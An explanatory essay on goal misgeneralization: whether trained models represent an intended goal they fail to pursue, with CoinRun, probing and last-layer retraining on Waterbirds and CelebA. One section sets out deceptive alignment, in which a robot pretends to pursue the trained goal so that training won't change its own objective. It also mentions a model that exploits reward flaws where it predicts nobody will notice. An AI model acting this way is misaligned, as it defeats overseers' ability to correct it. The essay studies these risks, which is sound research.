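# Whether a model knows the intended goal it fails to pursue

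## Background: learning the wrong goal, and learning features without relying on them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on this game with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ran past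 the coin to the wall.

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to achieve, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that coincided with the intended one in training. For the CoinRun agent, the obvious candidates are reaching the right-hand wall and moving right, which lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues favour "move right" for the part of the agent that picks its moves.

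The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike in specification gaming, where designers write a flawed reward and the system scores highly by exploiting the flaw. Once the coin moves, the CoinRun agent scores badly on the same reward that trained it.

A network that steers past a coin may contain no information about coins, or it may represent the coin internally without that information affecting where the character goes. The agent's behaviour could be exactly the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which is true.

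### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent getting low reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward, $R$, the intended objective, and they call the reward the agent appears to optimize, $R'$, its behavioral objective.

Most of the work in this definition falls on "capably", since an agent can also earn low reward by getting stuck. To make the word precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation, $\tau$ came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. On the other, it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for choosing actions that serves no particular goal. Each explanation averages over its possibilities, with prior weights $\eta$ for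 how plausible each goal or rule was to begin with:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$. It is hard to explain a character crossing a whole level past every obstacle without assuming it has a goal, but jittering in a corner needs no such assumption, so it counts as a failure of capability. The same method also ranks the goals an agent might have, because each goal gains weight in proportion to how likely it made the observed trajectory. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method is hard to use outside small settings, because a useful prior over goals is difficult to define and the sums soon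 become too large to compute. For CoinRun they show only that a plausible proxy goal fits the behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it on the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. They call the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

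Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training it shares the world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck and does nothing coherent, which is a failure of skill. If they swap the expert for a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it through the obstacles and accumulates penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. One reason researchers worry more about a wrong goal than a broken skill is that an agent pursuing the wrong goal skilfully can do more damage.

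The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ on an agent that runs purposefully to the wall and that nobody could quickly tune to fetch the coin. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues' does not, because the agent lacks a capability that the intended goal needs. Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as a language model working from examples in its prompt.

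Neither definition requires a goal inside the system, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model can meet theirs without internally representing any goal or desiring to pursue one. Their approach borrows from the "intentional stance", the practice of describing a system by whatever goals best predict its behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stronger notion, planning towards internally-represented goals, which a system does when it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest case is a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will do and one that predicts how much reward the result will bring. If the reward predictions are biased, improving the action predictions only makes the planner better at reaching the wrong outcomes.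 The CoinRun agent has no such explicit planner, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far networks like it plan towards goals implicitly.

### How training leaves the goal undecided

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why a correct reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. It calls a game level non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is non-distinguishing. Moving the coin to a ledge halfway along makes the level distinguishing, because an agent that heads straight for the wall now misses the reward.

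Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing and that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If one level in a thousand has a misplaced coin, the shortfall is at most 0.001. Real training stops near the best score without reaching it, so it can easily leave an error that small uncorrected. In the original CoinRun set-up $\alpha$ was zero, so the reward did not favor pursuing the coin over pursuing the wall.

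This argument shows only that a proxy goal can survive training. Which goal an agent learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that bring reward more often along the way. They also note that an agent will pursue a proxy in new levels only if its training was varied enough to teach robust skills. An agent that has only memorized a string of button presses will fail in a new level without pursuing any goal.

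### Core and spurious features

Image classifiers have a similar problem. To study it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would label about 95 percent of the training images correctly, but it would mislabel all 56 of those.

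The bird is the core feature here and the background is the spurious feature. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting such classifiers, defines core features as those that causally determine the correct label, and spurious features as those that correlate with it mainly through irrelevant peculiarities of the dataset. In its example, the task is to recognize blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length are spurious features that predict the label fairly well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite a more serious example in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, where networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave visible in their chest X-rays.

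A correlation can be spurious even when the data represent the world accurately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that waterbirds really do spend more time near water. A perfectly representative set of photographs would therefore still link the bird to the background. The background is spurious because of the task. If the designers had wanted to sort the images by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the distraction. We can't tell from the images and labels which task they wanted, just as we can't tell from a set of levels with the coin always at the wall whether the designers cared about coins or walls. Whether a feature is spurious, or a goal is a proxy, always depends on what someone intended.

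The survey also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which is a spurious correlation that a model bases its decisions on. A model trained on Waterbirds, for example, could in principle rely on the birds alone.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer works on raw pixels, and some activations in later layers may track things like the shape of a beak or the presence of water. The last layer is usually linear, which means it computes a score for each label by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

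A made-up example with two activations shows how such a network can register the bird and still get it wrong. Let $b$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $g$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and let the last layer compute

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,b + 1.0\,g,$$

answering "waterbird" if the score is positive. For a waterbird on land the score is $0.3 - 1.0 = -0.7$, and the network answers "landbird". Yet $b$ recorded the bird correctly. The error lies entirely in the two weights, and a new pair of weights would remove it without any change to the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that real classifiers are often in roughly this position, and last-layer retraining, the remedy they propose, fits only a new final layer.

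In a real network, activations don't come with labels like "bird", and the information may be spread over thousands of them. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from one layer's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the original network on a set of inputs, saves the layer's activations, labels each input for the property, and trains the probe on the activations and labels while keeping the original network fixed. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the property is decodable from that layer. For Waterbirds the property could be the type of bird, and for CoinRun it could be whether a coin is on the screen, or where it is.

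A probe can decode information that the network does not use. A network uses a piece of information if changing its representation of that information changes what it does. Belinkov stresses that the experimenter trains the probe separately from the network, so the probe's success shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the network's output depends on it. In the example above, the probe would do just as well if the network's weight on $b$ were zero.

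Many probes return a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the answer counts as yes. A common measure that avoids this choice is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe for coins gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two screens with a coin, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two screens without, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly (it puts the 0.4 below the 0.6), and its AUROC is 0.75. When positive cases are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because even a small error rate on many negatives can produce more false alarms than there are positives.

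### From the bird to the coin

An image classifier can learn features that identify a bird but still use the background to choose its label. Similarly, an agent might represent the coin it was meant to collect but run to the wall instead.

The two cases are similar. In work on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues describe both as competent behaviour that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. But a goal is more than a feature of an image. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the two cases because goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions, whereas earlier work on shortcuts concerned the input-output rule a model learns. An agent's activations could track the coin as one more object on the screen, like a crate or an enemy, while nothing in the network represents it as something to reach. Whether that would count as representing the intended goal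 is partly a matter of definition.

The question applies well beyond games. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers train today's leading AI systems in several stages, typically self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning from human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Developers intend some of these stages to shape the values the system will act on. A language model that has read a great deal about what people want has had far more opportunity to represent its designers' intentions than a CoinRun agent had to represent the point of a coin. But Ngo and colleagues warn against assuming that a highly capable model will adopt the goal its developers wanted just because it understands that goal. They argue that the training algorithm selects for low training loss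 and for whatever its inductive biases favour, and that understanding the right goal does not by itself give that goal any influence over the model's behaviour.

The answer matters a great deal for correcting such a system. If the network already represents the intended goal but gives it too little weight, a small set of examples in which the two goals call for different behavior could be enough to correct it, much as new final weights would repair the toy classifier above. If the network does not represent the intended goal, the designers have to teach it, which takes training in enough situations where the proxy fails, with a reliable reward in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prefer a method that searches for such situations automatically, but they still have to assume that designers can train in the situations it finds and that the reward there is reliable.

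## What it would mean for a model to know the intended goal

The claim that a model represents the intended goal could mean that it represents where the coin is, whether the character has collected it, or the fact that the designers wanted the character to collect it. A model can represent any one of these without the others, and good evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another.

### The target, success and the designers' intent

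Knowledge of the target is knowledge of the thing the goal is about, such as the coin's position. *Understanding RL Vision* studied an agent trained to play CoinRun and found features in its network that detect various objects in the game. A feature that responded to coins would be knowledge of this kind. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on moving through a grid one step at a time towards a goal square, using a map written as text. Probes on the model's activations recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square. As with the coin, recovering the square's position doesn't by itself show that the model represents the square as somewhere to go.

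Knowledge of success means knowing whether the system has achieved the goal. CoinRun gives an agent little opportunity for such knowledge. In the original game, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, a level ends when the character collects the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent therefore never has to choose a move after collecting the coin, and knowledge of success would have to be a prediction that the reward is about to arrive. The agent's critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, is the obvious place to look for this prediction. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the component that picks the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference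 at any stage.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that sorts any list, and the model writes one that returns only the sorted version of the user's example. The model has knowledge of success if something in its activations distinguishes that program from one that sorts any list.

Knowing the designers' intent means knowing that they wanted this outcome. A CoinRun agent can hardly learn this, since its input is a picture of the game, which doesn't show what anyone wants. A language model can learn it from its prompt or its training text. Ngo and colleagues expect training to encourage this knowledge, because a model that has to follow requests does better if it understands what people typically want from such systems.

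A system can easily have one of these three kinds of knowledge without another. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues studied receives its past reward as part of its input, so it has information about success, such as that its last visit was a mistake, but no information about the target, which is the sphere it should visit next. A language model that reads "the player is supposed to collect the coin" and sees no screen has information about the intent but can't tell where the coin is or whether the player has it. A program that checks whether code sorts correctly has knowledge of success but doesn't represent that anyone asked for sorted lists.

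### From input to pursuit

A model can also possess the same piece of information to different degrees. For the position of the coin, the grades are:

- Present in the input: the coin's pixels are on the screen. This takes no learning, and a photograph of the screen would contain the same information.
- Decodable: a probe can predict the coin's position from the network's activations.
- Used for something: changing the network's representation of the position changes something further on, such as the critic's estimate or the timing of a jump.
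- Able to govern behaviour: a small change to the rest of the network, or to its instructions, would make this representation decide where the character goes.
- Pursued: the agent picks its moves because they lead to the coin, and it takes another route if the coin moves or something blocks the way.

A language model may be given its designers' intent as a sentence in the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as $j + o - 6$ and then evaluates it. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also stated the rule that the computer should give the expression's value once the values of all variables are known. When the user asked for $6 + 2$, Gopher asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. The rule was in the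 input, but we can't tell from this exchange whether Gopher failed to register that no unknowns were left or registered this and asked anyway.

A network's weights can also store information that is absent from the current input. A language model's general knowledge of what people want from a computer program would be an example.

Whether a property is decodable depends partly on the probe. The screen shows where the coin is, so a powerful enough probe could compute its position from the raw pixels without using the agent's network. Belinkov reports that some researchers prefer simple probes, such as linear ones, and that one worry is that complex probes infer features the network doesn't use.

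A model can also use information about an object without pursuing the object. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some of their grids and removed the door it would have opened, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal square 98.9 percent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The key apparently affected where the model went, though it would be strange to call the key its goal.

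"Able to govern behaviour" has the vaguest boundary, because it depends on how large a change we allow. With enough retraining, almost any network could learn to chase coins, including one that had no information about them beforehand. Shah and colleagues' idea of a capability that quick tuning can bring out is vague in the same way.

Testing which goal a model pursues requires telling apart goals that would explain the same behaviour. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent kept going, passing through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

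### A network whose answer never changes

One way to look for unused knowledge in a network is to collect its mistakes and check whether a probe gets them right. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied a language model in which a probe on the activations often found the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, they use a tiny example to show that such a result is weak evidence of unused knowledge.

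Let $Z$ be the correct answer to a question with two options, 0 and 1, each equally likely. The network's last activation, $R$, is equal to $Z$. From $R$ the network computes a score for each option,

$$S = (0,\; Z-2),$$

and it answers with the option that has the higher score.

If $Z=0$ the scores are $(0,-2)$, and if $Z=1$ they are $(0,-1)$. The network answers 0 both times, so it gets half of the questions wrong. A probe on $R$ gives the correct answer to every question the network gets wrong. The network doesn't lose this answer when it computes its scores, because adding 2 to the second score recovers $Z$ exactly.

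To put this in terms of information, let $H(Z\mid X)$ be the uncertainty about $Z$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $X$. The network computes $S$ from $R$, and its answer $\hat Z$ from $S$. A step like this can lose information about $Z$ but can't add any, so

$$H(Z\mid R)\;\le\; H(Z\mid S)\;\le\; H(Z\mid \hat Z).$$

In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1. All of the loss happens at the last step, when the network picks the higher score. Comparing a probe on $R$ with the network's answers covers only the first and last values, so it can't show at which step the loss occurs.

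CoinRun could work the same way. Suppose $Z=1$ means that the coin is now behind the character, and the two scores are for continuing right and for turning back. When the character runs past the coin, the score for turning back goes up by 1, which is never enough to make the character turn back. It runs to the wall exactly as it would if the network contained no information about coins.

Whether this network uses $Z$ depends on whether we count the scores as part of what the network does, because changing $R$ from 0 to 1 changes the second score but not the answer. The same scores would visibly affect behaviour if the network instead drew its answer at random with the usual softmax probabilities, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. It would then answer 1 about 12 percent of the time when $Z=0$ and about 27 percent of the time when $Z=1$.

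$Z$ can determine the answer if a single number is changed. Adding 1.5 to the second score turns the scores into $(0,\,Z-0.5)$, and the network is then right every time. Setting $R$ to 3, a value that no question produces, also makes the network answer 1, because the second score becomes $3-2=1$. An experimenter who set $R$ that high would see the answer change and might conclude that $R$ normally determines it, although it never does in the unmodified network.

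### Modelling an objective and internalizing it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses trained systems that themselves search for actions that do well by some objective. That objective may differ from the one the system is scored on in training. Such a system can hold information about the training objective in its own objective or in its model of the world. It has internalized the training objective if training adjusts its own objective until the two robustly match. If the training objective only becomes part of its model of the world, the system has modelled that objective but may still be pursuing something else.

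One of their examples is a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so their behavior in training doesn't distinguish them. But the reward arrives after the ten-second delay, which gives the agent enough information to work out that the reward depends on the lamp. An agent could model this correctly and still value button presses for their own sake.

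Hubinger and colleagues suggest that internalizing an objective and modeling it typically differ in how the system gets the information. Training builds an internalized objective into the system, whereas a system can model an objective from information in its input, for example by reading about how developers train models like it. But training can also build in information about the objective that never becomes part of the system's own objective, such as an expectation about which tasks are likely to come up.

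They also describe a system whose objective points to its model of the training objective. Roughly, the system tries to achieve whatever it believes the training objective to be, so better information about that objective would improve its behaviour. A system that had fully internalized the training objective would have no reason to revise its own objective in response to such information, and a system with some unrelated objective would use the information only where it helped it achieve that objective.

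The distinction fits the CoinRun agent only loosely, because Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the agent searches over plans. The training objective also isn't quite the same as the designers' intent. Even when the reward is correct and both favor the same outcomes, an agent could represent that coins bring points without representing that anybody wants coins collected. If the reward is flawed, for example because a coding model is rewarded for passing weak tests, the model could know exactly what earns reward and still be wrong about what its designers wanted.

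### Knowing the intent without pursuing it

Suppose we establish that a model knows what its designers want but pursues a different goal in a new situation. This could be ordinary goal misgeneralization in a model that separately learned what its designers wanted. Nothing in training required the model to connect that knowledge with its choices.

It could also be what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects that misbehaving would lead training to change its objective. They give three conditions for this: the system must have an objective that extends across training updates, have some model of the objective that training selects it for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. Knowing the training objective is therefore necessary for deceptive alignment but not sufficient.

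They illustrate the incentive with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. The robot knows this, and knows that if it goes to B during training, training will replace its objective with reaching A. It would then reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. With $n$ episodes after training, pretending to pursue A brings $n$ visits to B instead of one, so the robot does better by pretending whenever $n$ is greater than 1.

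Unlike an innocent misgeneralizer, this robot scores well in training even though its goal conflicts with the intended goal there. An innocent misgeneralizer would lose reward on levels where the two goals require different behavior, so adding some of those levels to its training may correct it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's generalization, which is what we'd expect if the original failure was innocent. A deceptively aligned agent would go to the coin in those levels too, and its objective could survive.

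A representation of the intended goal that strongly affects a model's behaviour therefore isn't always reassuring. The robot's representation of corner A determines every move it makes during training, so altering that representation would change its behaviour, whereas altering the corresponding representation in an innocent misgeneralizer might have no effect.

Ngo and colleagues describe a simpler possibility, in which a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Such a model must know what its supervisors want, but it needs no plan for what to do after training. Because this behavior depends on a flawed reward, it isn't goal misgeneralization, but a probe for knowledge of intent could give the same reading in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and the CoinRun agent gives no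 sign of meeting any of the three conditions.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a language model plays CoinRun from a text description and runs past the coin to the wall. If someone pauses the game and asks what the player is supposed to do, it replies "collect the coin". The model may have known this while it was playing, or it may have worked it out only in response to the question, which is itself a new input. To find out whether the information was there during play, an experimenter would have to look at activations from play in which nobody had asked the question. Ngo and colleagues make the related point that language models have a great deal of factual knowledge but don't reliably apply it in every context.

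By the grades above, the designers' intent governs this model's answers but not its moves, so when we say "able to govern behaviour" we have to specify which behaviour we mean. If adding "remember to collect the coin" to the prompt makes the model go for the coin, then the intended goal can also govern its moves, although the reminder supplies some of the information. The model's reply may also be just a guess, since anyone who has heard of video games would guess that the player should collect the coin. A better test would use an intention that nobody could guess, such as collecting the coin only in levels without enemies, and would tell the model about it well before the game.

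In the other case, the model represents the intended goal only as a fact about other people. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of human writers and use these representations to imitate the writers. A model could represent "the designers want the coin" much as it represents "the pirate in this story wants the treasure".

I think a model can know the intended goal by knowing a fact about other people, because the designers' intent is such a fact.

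A system can know what someone wants and support it, oppose it or be indifferent to it. A chess player, for example, models the opponent's plans in detail and constantly uses that model to defeat them. In a system that did this, a probe would find the opponent's goal, and changing that representation would change the system's moves, even though the system was working against the goal.

A probe for "what the designers want" may also respond to wanting in general, or to whatever the prompt mentions most. To check this, researchers need cases in which the designers want one thing and other people in the text want another. Still, a model of this kind has a representation of the designers' wishes, which the CoinRun agent probably lacks. If the model's objective came to point to that representation, the model would pursue the intended goal without having to learn from scratch what that goal is.

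### What each kind of evidence can support

If designers fit a new last layer to an image classifier and it then classifies birds correctly whatever the background, the old features contained usable information about the bird. This doesn't show that the features contained anything about what the designers wanted, because the designers supplied that through the labels they used to fit the new layer. The table lists the sense of "know" that each kind of evidence can support.

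| Evidence | Sense of "know" it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model competently heads for the proxy in a new situation | None; it shows only that the model isn't pursuing the intended goal there | Whether the model has any information about the intended goal |
| A probe predicts the target, success or the designers' intent from activations | Decodable | Whether anything in the model depends on the information |
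| Changing a representation, within its normal range, changes behaviour | Used for that behaviour | Whether the model is seeking the goal, avoiding it or working against it |
| Steering a representation beyond its normal range changes behaviour | Able to govern behaviour | Whether it affects behaviour in the unmodified model |
| A new last layer, or a little fine-tuning, produces the intended behaviour | Able to govern behaviour | How much the new training taught the model |
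| The model states what the designers wanted | Able to govern what the model says in that context | Whether the information was active when the model acted |
| The model reaches the intended goal in varied situations where the proxy would fail | Pursued, at least in those situations | Whether it pursues the goal for its own sake or as a means to something else |

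## Image classifiers that learn the right features and rely on the wrong ones

A classifier that mislabels a waterbird because the bird is standing on land may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these cases by retraining only the last layer and checking whether it can classify the birds correctly from the same features.

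### Last-layer retraining, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, spurious correlation included.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Run a separate set of images through the frozen layers and save the activations that the last layer would have received.
3. Sort these images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Keep every image in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. In this balanced set, the background gives no clue to the bird.
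4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, which chooses weights that give the correct labels a high probability.

Let $z_i$ be the saved activations for image $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The last step chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $c$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+c)}\right)+\kappa\sum_j |w_j|.$$

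The first term is small when the score $w\cdot z_i+c$ is large and has the same sign as the label. The second term, a regularization penalty of strength $\kappa$, pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. The penalty matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images, while the last layer has 2,048 activations. The researchers repeat the last two steps ten times with different random samples and average the resulting weights.

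The measure used is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy would hide poor performance on images with unusual backgrounds, because most images have the usual background.

The toy classifier from earlier, with one activation $b$ for the bird and one activation $g$ for the background, can also show where the original weights come from and how balanced data change them. Suppose that $b$ is now right for only 90 percent of images, whatever the background, while $g$ is always right about the background. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images. With enough data and no penalty, logistic regression weights each activation by the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. These are $\ln(0.90/0.10)\approx 2.20$ for the bird and $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$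 for the background, so

$$\text{score}=2.20\,b+2.94\,g.$$

For a waterbird on land that the network has correctly detected, $b=+1$ and $g=-1$. The score is about $-0.75$, and the network answers "landbird". In the balanced set the background matches the bird only half of the time, so its log-odds are zero and the new last layer computes

$$\text{score}=2.20\,b.$$

The same two activations now give $+2.20$, and the network classifies the image as "waterbird". Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 90 percent. The original weights were reasonable, since the background was the more reliable clue in the training data.

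Real networks seem to add up evidence in much the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The four groups in the Waterbirds training set contain 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. In the two small groups, the bird does not match the background. Kirichenko and colleagues made several versions of the dataset and trained a standard 50-layer network on each. They tested every network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

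When the background matched the bird in 95 percent of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on images with a grey background. When the background always matched, accuracy fell to 38.4 percent on ordinary images but was still 94 percent on grey backgrounds. A network trained on balanced data did only slightly better on grey backgrounds, at 94.7 percent. The grey-background test is useful evidence because it involves no retraining that could have taught the network about birds.

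The result also held when the researchers trained networks to name the background, which made the bird the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1 percent on ordinary images and 92.7 percent on images with the bird removed. So a special tendency to rely on backgrounds doesn't explain the original failure.

Last-layer retraining then produced large gains on the standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. Blond men, the rare group, make up 1 percent of that dataset. Gains on text were smaller. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "no" and "never" are the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from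 65.9 to 74.7 percent. In toxic comment detection, where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature, it rose from 55.6 to 70.1 percent.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent because the new last layer no longer uses a clue that usually works. This average weights each group by its share of the training data.

They also removed the rare groups before training the network and brought them back only to fit the last layer. This raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9 to 89.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 21.7 to 89.0 percent on CelebA. Taken at face value, these results mean that the networks learned to recognize birds and hair colour from data in which the shortcut never failed.

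### What ImageNet pretraining contributes

But the researchers had followed common practice and started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. The features could have come from that earlier training, in which case the network learned little about birds from the misleading dataset and merely kept what it already knew. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out each stage of training in turn.

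| Source of the frozen features | Waterbirds, before and after retraining | CelebA, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The dataset itself only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from ImageNet pretraining. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network, whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds, gave 88.7 percent worst-group accuracy. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first added only about four points. Without ImageNet pretraining, last-layer retraining reached 53.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dataset, because fewer than 5,000 images are too few to learn good features from scratch.

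Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, had a similar result. ImageNet features that they hadn't trained on Waterbirds labels supported 93.2 percent after last-layer retraining, and training on the labels raised this to 95.0 percent. (They counted only two groups, one for each background, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

The Waterbirds result therefore shows that the network contains good information about birds and underuses it, but the result is poor evidence that training on a misleading correlation produces such information.

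CelebA is better evidence for that, because retraining reached 85.0 percent with no pretraining. But gender is a weak shortcut for hair colour. Women who aren't blond make up 44 percent of the images, blond women 14 percent, and men who aren't blond 41 percent. Most women and nearly all men aren't blond, so a classifier using only gender would do best by always answering "not blond", which would be right 85 percent of the time. The network trained from scratch averaged 95.7 percent, so it must have learned something besides gender. CelebA shows that networks learn the core feature when the shortcut alone isn't accurate enough, which is easier to believe than that they learn it even when the shortcut would be sufficient.

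### Dominoes and the perfect shortcut

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the shortcut nearly always works and the network has no pretraining. They used the Dominoes datasets, where each image is one picture stacked above another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom picture determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

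When the top digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom pictures alone. This strongly supports the original claim, because the network started from random weights and the shortcut was simple and reliable.

When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0 percent on the worst group. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported complete reliance on the simple feature, but covered only the networks' answers. Kirichenko and colleagues still got high accuracy for the handwritten digits and the clothing after replacing the last layer, but not for the cars and trucks.

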